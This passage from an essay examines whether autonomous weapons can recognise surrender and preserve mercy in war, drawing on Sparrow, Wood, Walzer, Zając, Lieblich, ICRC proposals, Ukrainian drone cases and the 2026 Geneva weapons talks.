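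The third ground applies only if a wound leaves the soldier unable to defend himself. A man who has lost a leg may still be firing. Wood writes that infantry clearing a trench can hear a man scream and look at him before they shoot, but a helicopter crew overhead can't.

The conditions for keeping protection also require judgement. Firing a shot is plainly a hostile act, but a soldier with one hand raised who speaks into a radio might be telling his comrades to stop firing or where to aim. A running soldier might be escaping, or hurrying into captivity before his own side shells him.

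The phrase "should recognise" makes the test objective, so an attacker who carelessly fails to notice a white flag has no excuse. Courts judge him by the information reasonably available to him at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the facts, as they appeared to him, could justify the decision. Under this rule, if two soldiers attack the same wounded man, one can break the law and the other not, because different information was reasonably available to each.

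Finally, a surrender may be fake. The Protocol prohibits perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender, or to be incapacitated, in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A soldier who suspects a trick still has to decide whether his suspicion is reasonable, and an error either way can get someone killed.

### Why Sparrow thinks machines will struggle

The philosopher Sparrow concentrates on the ethics of surrender and leaves the legal questions to lawyers. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that an autonomous weapon can tell military targets from civilian ones, but he thinks surrender is a harder problem, for two reasons.

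The first difficulty is perceiving that someone is surrendering. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that profile. To spare him, the weapon has to recognise his surrender as well as identify him as a soldier, and smoke, fog and poor light make both harder.

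The other reason is that signals of surrender depend on context. They vary between countries and between kinds of unit, and the two sides may not share the same conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions, and he distinguishes three. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. The last intention matters because surrendering resembles making a promise. If the soldier sincerely wishes to stop fighting, giving the signal is itself the act of surrender, and it changes him from a lawful target into an unlawful one.

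Fake surrenders make the problem worse. If a weapon spared everyone who raised his hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it came near and pick up their rifles after it left. If a unit opened fire just after the weapon called off an attack, the weapon might well detect this. But if the same unit raised its hands again, attacking it would require very high confidence that both surrenders were fake.

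Soldiers could surrender to a weapon that can't take prisoners, knowing that nobody was coming to collect them, and Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Armies might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous. Some writers hold that soldiers can surrender only if a unit is present to take control of them. Sparrow disagrees, and the Protocol's rule on releasing prisoners gives his view some support because it requires troops to spare even captives they can't keep.

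Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how reliable a machine would have to be, but does not choose between them. The first, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin defends, is that a machine only has to match what human soldiers actually do. The second is that it has to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, which many soldiers don't do in practice. The third is that it has to come close to perfection, because a soldier who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all. People who think the rules of war exist to reduce suffering should accept the first standard, since any machine that meets it does no worse than the soldiers it replaces. Those who think the rules protect individual rights will want at least the second.

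Sparrow considers four ways around the problem. One is to make the weapon ask a person before each strike. It would then no longer be autonomous, and would be useless where the enemy jams communications or events move too fast for people. Another is to restrict what it attacks, for example to other unmanned systems or to troops who are firing. Soldiers would soon learn to hold their fire whenever such a weapon was near, which is legitimate, and the weapon could not attack troops who were manoeuvring or moving into position.

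A third possibility is to give troops an electronic beacon that signals surrender on an agreed frequency. Warships and tanks could carry one, but irregular fighters probably would not, and a soldier who had lost his beacon would have no way to surrender to a machine. Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of fighting in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as submarine warfare. Infantry fighting in a city or a jungle is the least suitable.

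### How long the weapon is on its own

This does not rule out every weapon that cannot recognize surrender. A homing torpedo can travel for up to forty minutes before it hits a ship, and the crew might surrender in that time. Sparrow says the sinking would then be a tragedy but not a war crime, if the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering. The person who fired the torpedo had looked at that ship and judged that it was still fighting. Sparrow describes such a weapon as on a tight leash.

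A weapon on a long leash searches for its own targets over a longer time. Sparrow imagines an underwater vehicle with orders to attack all military shipping across a wide area. The longer it searches, the more chances there are for somebody to surrender between launch and impact. The risk of attacking people who have surrendered doesn't rise in proportion to the time, though, because captors eventually take surrendered crews away. The person who launches the vehicle also knows little or nothing about the particular ships it will find.

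The risk that a weapon will carry out a forbidden strike on a surrendered target depends on at least three things. Suppose the weapon will strike *n* targets unless it recognises that they have surrendered. Each target has a probability *p* of having surrendered before impact, and the weapon fails to recognise a surrender with probability *q*. The expected number of surrendered targets it strikes is then *n* × *p* × *q*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a torpedo that cannot recognise surrender is fired at one ship with a 0.1% chance of surrendering before impact. The expected number is 1 × 0.001 × 1, or 0.001. Now suppose an underwater hunter will engage 40 ships, each with a 5% chance of having surrendered, and misses one surrender in ten. Its expected number is 40 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.2, which is 200 times the torpedo's even though the hunter is far better at recognising surrender.

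A commander might accept responsibility for that risk if it were low enough. Sparrow offers two objections. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person whose life is at stake, and a commander who calculates the risk before launch gives no thought to that person. Second, sending out such a weapon may break the ban on denying quarter, because the commander knows, or should know, that some people will have no chance to surrender to it. If the ban only forbids denying quarter deliberately, a commander who regrets his weapon's limits has not broken it, but if it requires commanders to keep surrender possible, he may have broken it.

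Sparrow admits that he has not settled the question. He can imagine the risk being low enough, but he still has the intuition that it is wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

### The argument that the law asks for less

Wood, who works on military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, thinks critics such as Sparrow hold machines to a standard that the law does not set. Article 41 protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender. The soldier has to make that intention clear, and his enemies have no duty to guess it. The recognised gestures also tend to disarm the person who makes them, since a soldier cannot fire a rifle with both hands raised. Wood says machines can reliably recognise such gestures, and that some existing systems already have this ability.

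Wood's answer meets much of Sparrow's case. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, and although the three intentions describe well what surrendering is, an attacker does not need to detect them to recognize a surrender. A soldier who accepts a surrender usually responds to a dropped weapon and raised hands, without working out what the other man intends. Wood's answer is less effective against fake surrenders. Someone faking a surrender also gives a clear signal, so a machine that responds only to the signal will either be fooled or, once its operators have lost patience, stop responding to it.

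Wood also relies on the Rendulic rule. The crew of a fast aircraft making repeated attacks on a trench can't tell which men its first pass has disabled, and the law does not require the impossible. He argues that what anyone can reasonably expect of a machine likewise depends on distance and sensors. A limited system may be lawful in some operations but not others, and Wood thinks a sufficiently important mission could justify using it despite the risk.

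Circumstances limit what a pilot can see, but an army chooses its drone's camera and software when it orders the drone. If less information always meant a lighter duty, an army could lighten its duties by buying cheaper sensors. The Protocol only partly prevents this. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking their target, which seems to include checking for surrender. But the article's requirement to choose weapons with care mentions only harm to civilians, so an army does not clearly violate it by buying a drone that can't recognise raised hands when it could buy one that can.

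The two philosophers also differ over who carries out the attack. Wood holds that a machine can't attack anybody, because it isn't an agent and only executes a process that a person has started. Sparrow takes this idea further, arguing that if the launch is itself the attack, it is an attack on everyone who meets the weapon's criteria, and the chance that one of them has surrendered grows with their number. The alternative is to treat the machine as a platform that launches its own attacks, but then nobody may be responsible for them. Wood's view avoids that problem and places a heavy burden on whoever launches the weapon.

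The ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people who use such weapons must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any change they could reasonably foresee. This is especially difficult when the target is a person, whose status can change moments before a strike. The ICRC and Wood agree that human beings carry the duty, but they disagree about how often anyone could fulfil it before launch. The ICRC's scepticism is hard to dismiss on a battlefield where soldiers regularly surrender.

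### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered many times to machines operated by people. In late 2022 the Ukrainian armed forces published a video telling Russian soldiers how to do it. A soldier could arrange a meeting through a government hotline called "I Want to Live", wait for a small drone, and follow it to Ukrainian troops.

In May 2023, the Russian soldier Ruslan Anitin surrendered to a Ukrainian drone without arranging it in advance. He was alone in a trench near Bakhmut, under attack from drones, when he gestured to the camera that he wanted to give up, the Wall Street Journal reported. The Ukrainians watching the video called off the attack and dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone. He walked across open ground to their lines and came under fire from his own side on the way.

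In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had used ground robots and drones to capture a fortified position in the Kharkiv region, and the men in it, without risking any infantry. A robot carrying explosives had blown up the entrance to a dugout. When a second robot approached, the survivors held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines.

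These cases weaken the idea that nobody can surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners. A drone can lead a man to people who will accept his surrender, if he cooperates. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could recognise surrender on its own. Anitin had to improvise in front of a camera, and no manual lists a piece of cardboard as a signal of surrender, but the operators understood at once. Software that reads text could also treat the cardboard as a surrender, but only if its designers had allowed written words to stop an attack, and any soldier with a pen could then try to stop one that way.

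The test is also harder to apply during the walk to captivity. A man crossing a field under shellfire stops, crouches, runs and changes direction, and a program that checks for escape attempts may classify these movements as one. The operator who has been communicating with him through notes and the drone's movements knows that he is still surrendering.

### The drones near Bakhmut

Autonomous drones have also killed soldiers in the same part of Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first such attack, about two years earlier. Ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

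On its own, the remark isn't a refusal of quarter, though it sounds like one. The crime under the Rome Statute requires a declaration or an order from someone in command, and Kokhanovskyy is a drone maker who was predicting what his drones would do. An artillery officer could make the same prediction about a heavy bombardment. The law has never treated a bombardment as a denial of quarter merely because nobody is likely to survive it, and attackers don't normally have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they open fire.

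A gunner firing shells from miles away can't see a man raise his hands, but a drone that picks out its own target has to sense him in order to hit him. A swarm makes this more troubling because its drones may strike at different times. By the time the seventh drone dives, the second may have left its target unconscious, which protects him under the third ground in Article 41. Software that looks only for the shape of a soldier would still treat him as a target.

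Sparrow's idea of a leash gives an unclear answer here because it combines how long a weapon operates with how freely it chooses its targets. A flight of a few minutes is a tight leash, but a free choice among whoever happens to be in a field is closer to a long one. Much would depend on what the Ukrainians knew before the launch. If they had been watching these soldiers and could see that they were still fighting, the attack resembles firing a torpedo at a warship. If they only chose a field and left the software to find people in it, no human had considered the particular men who died.

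The reported facts therefore don't establish that the launch near Bakhmut denied anyone quarter, because nothing in them suggests that either man tried to surrender or that a commander wanted no survivors as an end in itself.

A regular practice would be harder to defend. A commander might know that his drones never stop attacking when soldiers raise their hands, and still keep sending them to places where enemy soldiers have been surrendering. He issues no order that there shall be no survivors, and he may wish that the drones were better. But Article 40 also forbids *conducting hostilities* on that basis, and those words would add little to the ban on orders if they covered only commanders who say what they are doing. This favours the broader of the two readings that Sparrow describes, at least where the commander has another weapon that would let people surrender.

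Such a commander could still escape punishment, because the crime in the Rome Statute is declaring that no quarter will be given. A state might therefore break the Protocol without any individual being guilty of that crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a wider gap, since prosecutors have to prove intent for a specific attack. He cites a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen a category of target rather than a victim. A drone programmed to attack soldiers raises the same problem, because that category includes soldiers who have surrendered unless someone excludes them.

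### The Geneva talks and the Red Cross proposal

States had a chance to start closing such gaps in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major military power, proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

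JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

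In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had told delegates in August that it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also mentioned possible violations of the ban on denying quarter. The ICRC therefore proposed adding to the draft a prohibition, in all circumstances, on any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. It would also limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships.

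ICRC (2026) describes the aim as preventing the most unacceptable weapons, not banning all of them. The model is the landmine treaty. An anti-personnel mine can't recognise surrender either. States eventually stopped looking for ways to use mines carefully and agreed to ban them, although several major military powers never joined the treaty.

A prohibition of this kind is much easier to turn into a machine constraint than Article 41. An inspector could read the target profile before the weapon left the factory, and nobody would have to judge whether a person had clearly expressed an intention to surrender. But the prohibition would also ban weapons that recognise surrender at least as well as soldiers do. Wood would regard that as a loss, since he thinks a discriminating machine can be more humane than a bomb.

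The ban would not remove the need to recognise surrender, however, because tanks and warships are military by nature and have people inside them. Sparrow thinks a machine could plausibly learn to spot a reversed turret, open hatches and a crew standing on top of their vehicle. If its designers haven't taught it to, the ICRC's proposed wording would still let it attack the tank, and the crew's lives would depend on someone watching who could call off the strike.

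## Sparing an enemy the law permits a soldier to kill

The duty of quarter does not protect a soldier who is asleep, eating breakfast or running away, and his enemies may legally kill him without warning. Soldiers sometimes spare such a man anyway. Because no rule requires this, it is closer than quarter to what many philosophers mean by mercy, a gift freely given. Some critics of autonomous weapons fear that machines would end the practice.

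### Naked soldiers

The poet Robert Graves was sniping during the First World War when he saw a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who was a better shot and hit the German. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) presented this story with four others from soldiers' letters and memoirs. Philosophers now call anyone in the German's position a "naked soldier", even if he is clothed.

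In 1917 another poet, Wilfred Owen, was marching along a sunken road when a lone German ran at his unit with his head down and his arms stretched out. Nobody offered to shoot, because he looked too funny, and the British soon took him prisoner. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. At Anzio, in the Second World War, the British soldier Raleigh Trevelyan told a comrade to scare off a German who was wandering about enjoying the sunrise. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, had taken aim at an Austrian officer when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too, and he couldn't shoot. He asked his corporal to do it, but the corporal also refused.

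The law allowed soldiers to shoot each of these men, because none was wounded, captured or surrendering. The bather was unarmed, but he was in his own lines and would soon be armed again. Orwell's man was probably carrying a message to an officer. The Austrian belonged to a trench that the Italians had repeatedly failed to take. The German at Anzio could go back and tell his friends where the British trenches were, as a sergeant complained afterwards. Owen's German was an enemy at large near a British column, and his comical run did not signal surrender.

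Walzer calls these refusals acts of kindness. He compares them to supererogatory acts, except that the soldier does less than he is permitted to do rather than more than he has to. Lussu's account makes the comparison harder to accept. Lussu thought the war was necessary, he had obligations to his men, and he wrote, "I knew it was my duty to fire." The law of war left him free to shoot or not, but if he owed the shot to his own side, he broke a duty by sparing the Austrian.

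Commanders can also hold back. As Confederate troops abandoned Richmond in April 1865, General Ulysses Grant saw them crowding across a bridge and chose not to bring up his artillery. He said he "had not the heart" to fire on so many beaten and fleeing men, and that he hoped to capture them soon. Retreating troops haven't surrendered, so he could lawfully have shelled them. In *No Right To Mercy*, the Polish philosopher Maciej Zając (2020) takes the episode from a biography of Grant and points to its consequences. Over the next week, the men Grant had spared fought his own troops in some of the most desperate combat of the war, and he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas.

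### Whether the law already requires capture

Some of this restraint would be a duty if the law required soldiers to capture an enemy whenever they safely could. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, the American legal scholar Ryan Goodman (2013) argues that the law does require this in narrow circumstances. In his view, soldiers should not injure an enemy if capturing him would put him out of action, or kill him if injuring him would. Goodman bases this on two articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 35 bans methods of warfare that cause unnecessary suffering, and Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, which he takes to include anyone completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy. The ICRC had taken a similar position in 2009, quoting a maxim of its former vice-president Jean Pictet.

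One of Goodman's examples resembles Graves's story. A special forces unit secures a house and finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned. The soldiers could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the head. In another example, a fighter with a handgun is stuck at the bottom of a well without food or a rope. The platoon above is in no hurry, yet it drops three grenades on him. Goodman's rule could forbid both killings as manifestly unnecessary without making the soldiers criminals. He would also accept confining the duty to senior commanders. That would answer an objection from the Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven, who pointed out that a soldier doesn't carry a weapon for every situation as a golfer carries clubs.

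In *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill* (2013), Corn and colleagues answer that no treaty, custom or state practice supports a duty to capture instead of kill. They argue that the Protocol's rule against disproportionate harm protects only civilians, and that states would have included a similar rule for soldiers if they had wanted one. An army uses force to defeat the enemy as a whole, so it need not show that killing each soldier was necessary. An enemy who wants protection has to surrender. Corn and colleagues accept that governments often prefer capture as a matter of policy, but they fear that a legal duty would make soldiers hesitate in situations where that could get them killed. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, also rejected Goodman's reading of Article 35. He notes in *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to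 Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013) that Goodman called his criticism "riddled with errors".

The official commentary on the Protocol gives Goodman some support. It condemns the "deliberate and pointless extermination" of a defending enemy, and says that guards may kill an escaping prisoner only if nothing else will stop him. But the prisoner has already been in his enemy's power, and a commentary can't bind states to a rule they haven't accepted. Corn and colleagues probably have the better account of current law. Schmitt's *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013) also replied to Goodman, but the two later found common ground on who may be attacked. Their joint article in Just Security, *"Hunting" the October 7 Attackers* (2026), says that a current member of Hamas's armed organisation with a fighting role is "targetable around the clock".

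The dispute has little effect on Walzer's cases. Graves could not have captured a man 700 yards away in the German third line, and Orwell, Trevelyan and Lussu were in much the same position. Owen's unit could capture its German, and did. So even if Goodman is right, in most cases the law leaves a soldier to decide by his own conscience whether to shoot a naked enemy.

### The argument from compassion

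Critics of autonomous weapons argue that replacing soldiers with machines would take away a chance of survival that enemies now have, even if the machines never broke the law. They reason that the law permits a soldier to kill many people whom it would be better to spare. A soldier may recognise one of them as a fellow human being and hold his fire, whereas a machine attacks any lawful target it identifies.

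Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, thought the loss of any hope of mercy was the most offensive part of being killed by a machine. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wants to protect the soldier's freedom "not to pull the trigger". Better sensors would help a weapon recognise surrender, but they would not address either concern.

Zając, who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, considers the loss of mercy the only argument from human dignity that doesn't reduce to some other objection. He is less persuaded by the charge that machines treat people as objects, since human soldiers also have to treat an armed enemy mainly as a threat. But he doesn't think the loss of mercy justifies a ban. Supporters of a ban would have to show that people under attack have some claim to the chance of mercy, or at least that restraint depends on compassion and that machines would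 spare fewer people.

### Whether an enemy has a claim to mercy

Zając uses "dignity" to mean the worth that every person has simply as a person. He thinks an attack violates dignity only if it wrongs someone in a way that can be spelled out, and he calls it nonsense to say, "None of my rights were violated but my human dignity was." He takes a combatant's rights to be those in the law of war, including a right not to die needlessly or in needless pain and a right not to be attacked after surrendering. These are rights to a kind of treatment. Nobody has a right to have his killer feel a certain way, and nobody could check whether the killer did.

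The philosopher Daniel Restrepo disagrees about naked soldiers. He thinks they differ from other combatants because they don't know they are in danger, so they can't take cover, retreat or surrender, and because they are doing nothing of military value. Larry May, whose book *War Crimes and Just War* was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, would also decide whom soldiers may attack by whether people can defend themselves, which seems to favour sparing an unarmed bather.

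In *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, Zając replies to Restrepo that a vulnerable man may still be dangerous. Taliban fighters could do nothing about a drone they couldn't see, but some of them were killing and terrorising the people around them. Washing and sleeping are also part of a soldier's work, as stopping at red lights is part of driving across town. If a soldier were exempt from attack because he needed half an hour to finish his bath, a staff officer planning a summer offensive would be exempt too, and so would every unit on its way to the front.

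This is a strong answer to anyone who wants a general immunity for naked soldiers, but a more modest claim might survive it. Tasioulas gave offenders no right to mercy, only a right to present a case for it, and perhaps an enemy is likewise entitled to an attacker who is able to relent. Graves's bather, however, didn't know that anyone was aiming at him, so he could not present a case and had no hope of mercy to lose. A soldier who sees a drone coming may well hope for mercy, but the law already protects him if he can surrender and the drone can recognise his surrender.

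Heyns's point therefore applies mainly to people who know they are under attack and can't or won't surrender, such as the Confederates on the bridge. Even for them, the chance of mercy may be tiny. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander could in principle relent, when nobody expects him to.

### Restraint without compassion

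Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. Compassion of the kind Walzer describes requires seeing the other person. A bombardier at 25,000 feet doesn't see anyone, nor does a soldier firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away, and a drone operator may see only smudges moving on a screen. Infantry still meet their enemies at close range, so Heller's point limits the argument from compassion but doesn't refute it.

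Restraint can also have other sources. Grant expected to capture the men he spared. Commanders can order troops, or program machines, to hold fire when the law would let them shoot. Because a machine has no life of its own to protect, Zając thinks it could take risks to capture or wound an enemy where a frightened soldier would shoot to kill.

Compassion also helps soldiers notice unusual cases, and this role is harder to replace. Nobody drafting orders for a sniper would think to mention a man holding up his trousers. Paul Scharre, an American writer on autonomous weapons, recalls that his small unit was secretly watching a village used by the Taliban when a child of about six came out as a spotter. If the soldiers let the child go, they would fail in their mission and might face an attack by a much larger force. They never seriously considered killing the child. Zając concedes that a machine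 would treat the child like any other combatant unless someone had given it special instructions.

A machine can hold fire without compassion, but only in situations that someone has anticipated or that it can work out itself. Its restraint would be leniency, but not what Markosian calls mercy.

### Whether machines would spare fewer people

Statistics on American soldiers in Vietnam who fired at the enemy don't show how often soldiers spare someone they could legally kill. Heller relies on them when he says that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers kill when legally entitled to, and suggests that soldiers therefore rarely spare anyone. But a soldier who fires in battle may still occasionally let an enemy go when he finds him bathing, and every soldier in Walzer's five stories had fired at some point. Orwell wrote that such things happen "all the time in wars", but Walzer wonders what evidence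 he had, and neither side offers a count of how often soldiers spare an enemy.

In favour of machines, Zając predicts that they will capture more people and that armies will stop sending poorly trained conscripts and children against them, as armies stopped sending cavalry against machine guns. The war in Ukraine casts doubt on the second prediction. Drones there already hunt individual soldiers, as they did Ruslan Anitin, yet commanders still expose infantry to them.

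Zając also thinks that sparing active enemies does more harm than good, at least when the soldiers who spare them are fighting for a just cause. The man they spare may kill their comrades or the people they are defending. A soldier who takes that risk only on himself is generous, but he should not impose it on others without their consent. Heller says something similar about Anzio, where the German who enjoyed the sunrise may later have murdered prisoners. If enough soldiers showed such mercy, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending itself.

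This objection is weaker when machines bear the risk instead of soldiers. If drones hold the front line, an enemy who is spared while bathing and then picks up his rifle is mostly a danger to drones. Zając admits this in the case of child soldiers, writing that an army with machines at the front has no lives of its own there to weigh against the child's. His best argument against mercy is therefore weakest for the armies that rely most on machines, unless the spared enemy goes on to attack civilians.

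### Anger and revenge

A soldier who can pity an enemy can also hate him. Heyns himself granted that machines would not act out of revenge, panic, anger or spite. Heller cites a project tracking mass killing that lists 20 places where armed forces or groups deliberately kill more than 1,000 civilians a year. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order to kill civilians, but he thinks they obey far more often. A machine could refuse every time if its makers programmed it never to attack anyone it had identified as a civilian. Compassion does not prevent mistakes either, and by one estimate Heller quotes, misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

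Heller's comparison assumes that the people in charge want the machine to obey the law. A government that wanted a massacre could leave out that requirement, and nothing in its force would refuse the order. Zając accepts that perfectly obedient weapons would remove a barrier to unjust wars. He classes this as a worry about consequences rather than dignity, but that does not make it less serious.

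Zając also suggests that soldiers who show mercy to armed enemies tend to treat prisoners and civilians well, and that people may be unable to follow the law of war without sometimes being merciful. Soldiers trained never to spare a bathing enemy might therefore treat prisoners worse. This is a good reason to leave room for mercy in human soldiers, but it doesn't apply to machines, because their treatment of prisoners need not depend on how they treat bathers.

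A legal rule can restrain revenge without anyone feeling pity. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on an Israeli campaign to kill or capture everyone who took part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Schmitt and Goodman explain in Just Security that someone who took part in a past attack is a lawful target only if he belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities. According to media reports, the Israeli army's lawyers took this view and the army rejected some strikes as a result, although a military spokesperson appeared to deny this. If the reports are right, the rule protected people for whom the officials involved may have had no compassion.

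### A duty to decide at the time

The Israeli legal scholar Eliav Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, thinks arguments about human nature can't settle the matter, because critics of autonomous weapons can keep citing human compassion and defenders can keep citing human sadism. His own argument, developed with Eyal Benvenisti, starts from wars in which a powerful state fights an armed group in a territory whose government can't protect the people living there. The state's power over those people resembles an official's power over citizens, so Lieblich thinks it carries some of an official's duties, including the duty not to fetter discretion, which he supports with the *British Oxygen* case. He finds a similar idea in the Protocol's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians.

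Lieblich argues that a commander and his subordinates must keep using their judgement until someone pulls the trigger, for two reasons. Respect for a person requires the authorities to consider that person's own case, and in a complicated environment people make better decisions over time if they keep adjusting them. He thinks a weapon that runs on a program written beforehand can do neither, unless it can reflect on its own thinking much as humans do.

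He is more tentative about enemy soldiers. If the law lets soldiers kill an enemy soldier merely for being one, they have little left to decide. But the usual moral justification for killing enemy soldiers is that they are a threat, and that presumption can be false in a particular case. At a minimum, someone has to judge whether a soldier is *hors de combat*. If states came to accept a duty to capture, that person would have more to judge.

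Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people exercise discretion when they write the program. Lieblich answers that they exercise it too early. He also doesn't think the commander who launches the weapon can make up for this. A commander who can't predict what the weapon will do has not really decided whom it will attack, and a weapon simple enough to predict exactly would be too crude to comply with the law. Programming the weapon to freeze in complex situations doesn't help, because it takes judgement to recognise that a situation is complex.

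Heller sees advantages in deciding early, because programmers and launching officers can take their time, gather information and rest. By contrast, a person supervising a weapon during an attack has to decide in seconds, often while overloaded. Heller therefore adopts a proposal by the researcher M. L. Cummings to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". Under certification, people select a lawful target beforehand and make sure the weapon can carry out the mission lawfully.

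Certification works better for problems people can study in advance, such as how often a camera mistakes a tractor for a tank, than for unexpected cases like a six-year-old spotter. In *British Oxygen*, the minister could adopt a policy if he kept listening to applicants. By analogy, discretion used at the programming stage could satisfy Lieblich's duty if the weapon, or a person watching through it, could detect a new and relevant fact and call off the attack. A soldier in a trench can't apply to be spared, so the attacker would have to look for such facts.

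Lieblich's appeal to respect for the individual is harder to defend. Heller points out that armies have long used barrage fire, in which gunners aim at an area and hit whoever is in it. Lieblich excuses bullets and shells because so little can change between firing and impact. That fairly answers the worry about changing facts, but a gunner firing a barrage never considers any individual. Either barrages also fail to respect people, or the lack of individual attention is not enough to condemn an autonomous weapon. The need to adjust to changing facts is a stronger argument for Lieblich, and it supports limiting how long a weapon may operate after a person last looked at its targets.

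Even full discretion wouldn't guarantee leniency. An officer could consider the bather carefully, as Lieblich requires, and then order the shot.

### Sparing an enemy when it costs nothing

A designer who wanted a guarantee might instead forbid a weapon to kill a lawful target whenever sparing him would cost its own side nothing. The rule sounds almost too modest to object to. To apply it, the weapon would have to estimate at least the following:

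- *N*, the harm the man is likely to do before he leaves or the attack ends
- *p*, the probability that he will fight again
- *L*, the harm he would then do
- *I*, the value to the enemy of anything he can report

The expected loss from sparing him is then *N* + *pL* + *I*. In Graves's story, *N* and *I* were close to zero, but *p* was high because soldiers who take baths normally return to duty. Zając describes resting soldiers as a "reliably recurrent threat". If the rule applies only when the total is exactly zero, it will protect hardly anyone the attacker can't capture. It might cover the fighter in Goodman's well, since a platoon with time to spare could wait for him to give up.

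The designer could relax the rule by accepting a small expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that each spared bather has a 2 per cent chance of killing one person on the weapon's own side before the war ends. Sparing 50 bathers would then lead to one such death on average. Graves faced such a choice once and did not have to calculate the risk, but whoever sets the limit for a fleet of drones has to decide how many deaths to accept for the sake of sparing enemies. A drone that could capture the bather, or frighten him away as Trevelyan's comrade was told to do, might reduce the expected loss. The designer would also have to decide whether losing a drone counts towards that loss or is only a financial matter.

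Most of these quantities depend on things a camera can't see, such as the man's orders and state of mind. Zając imagines a sniper watching two soldiers in a trench, one cleaning his rifle and the other showering. The man with the rifle puts it down and lights a cigarette. While he smokes, he looks out over no man's land, which makes him a lookout. If he then opens a book on military strategy, the sniper can't tell whether he is working or relaxing. A weapon that followed each change would switch between sparing him and targeting him several times in ten minutes.

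An enemy who understood the rule could also exploit it. Zając observes that soldiers don't get themselves wounded or captured to gain an advantage, but they can easily look harmless. They could pretend not to have noticed a drone and walk back to safety, or send out their messengers half-dressed, then return to the fight once it left. The designer could require a sign that puts the soldier at a greater disadvantage, such as leaving all weapons behind and walking away from his own lines. But a soldier who does that has come close to surrendering, and the law already protects those who clearly surrender.

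The Lieber Code contained a rule of this general kind, which barred Union troops from firing on outposts, sentries and pickets except to drive them in. Walzer notes that attempts to confine killing to open battle have never lasted, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army. The weaker side depends on sniping and ambush and refuses to give them up. A strong army could still apply such a rule to its own drones without the enemy's agreement, especially if few of its soldiers were within reach of the people it spared.

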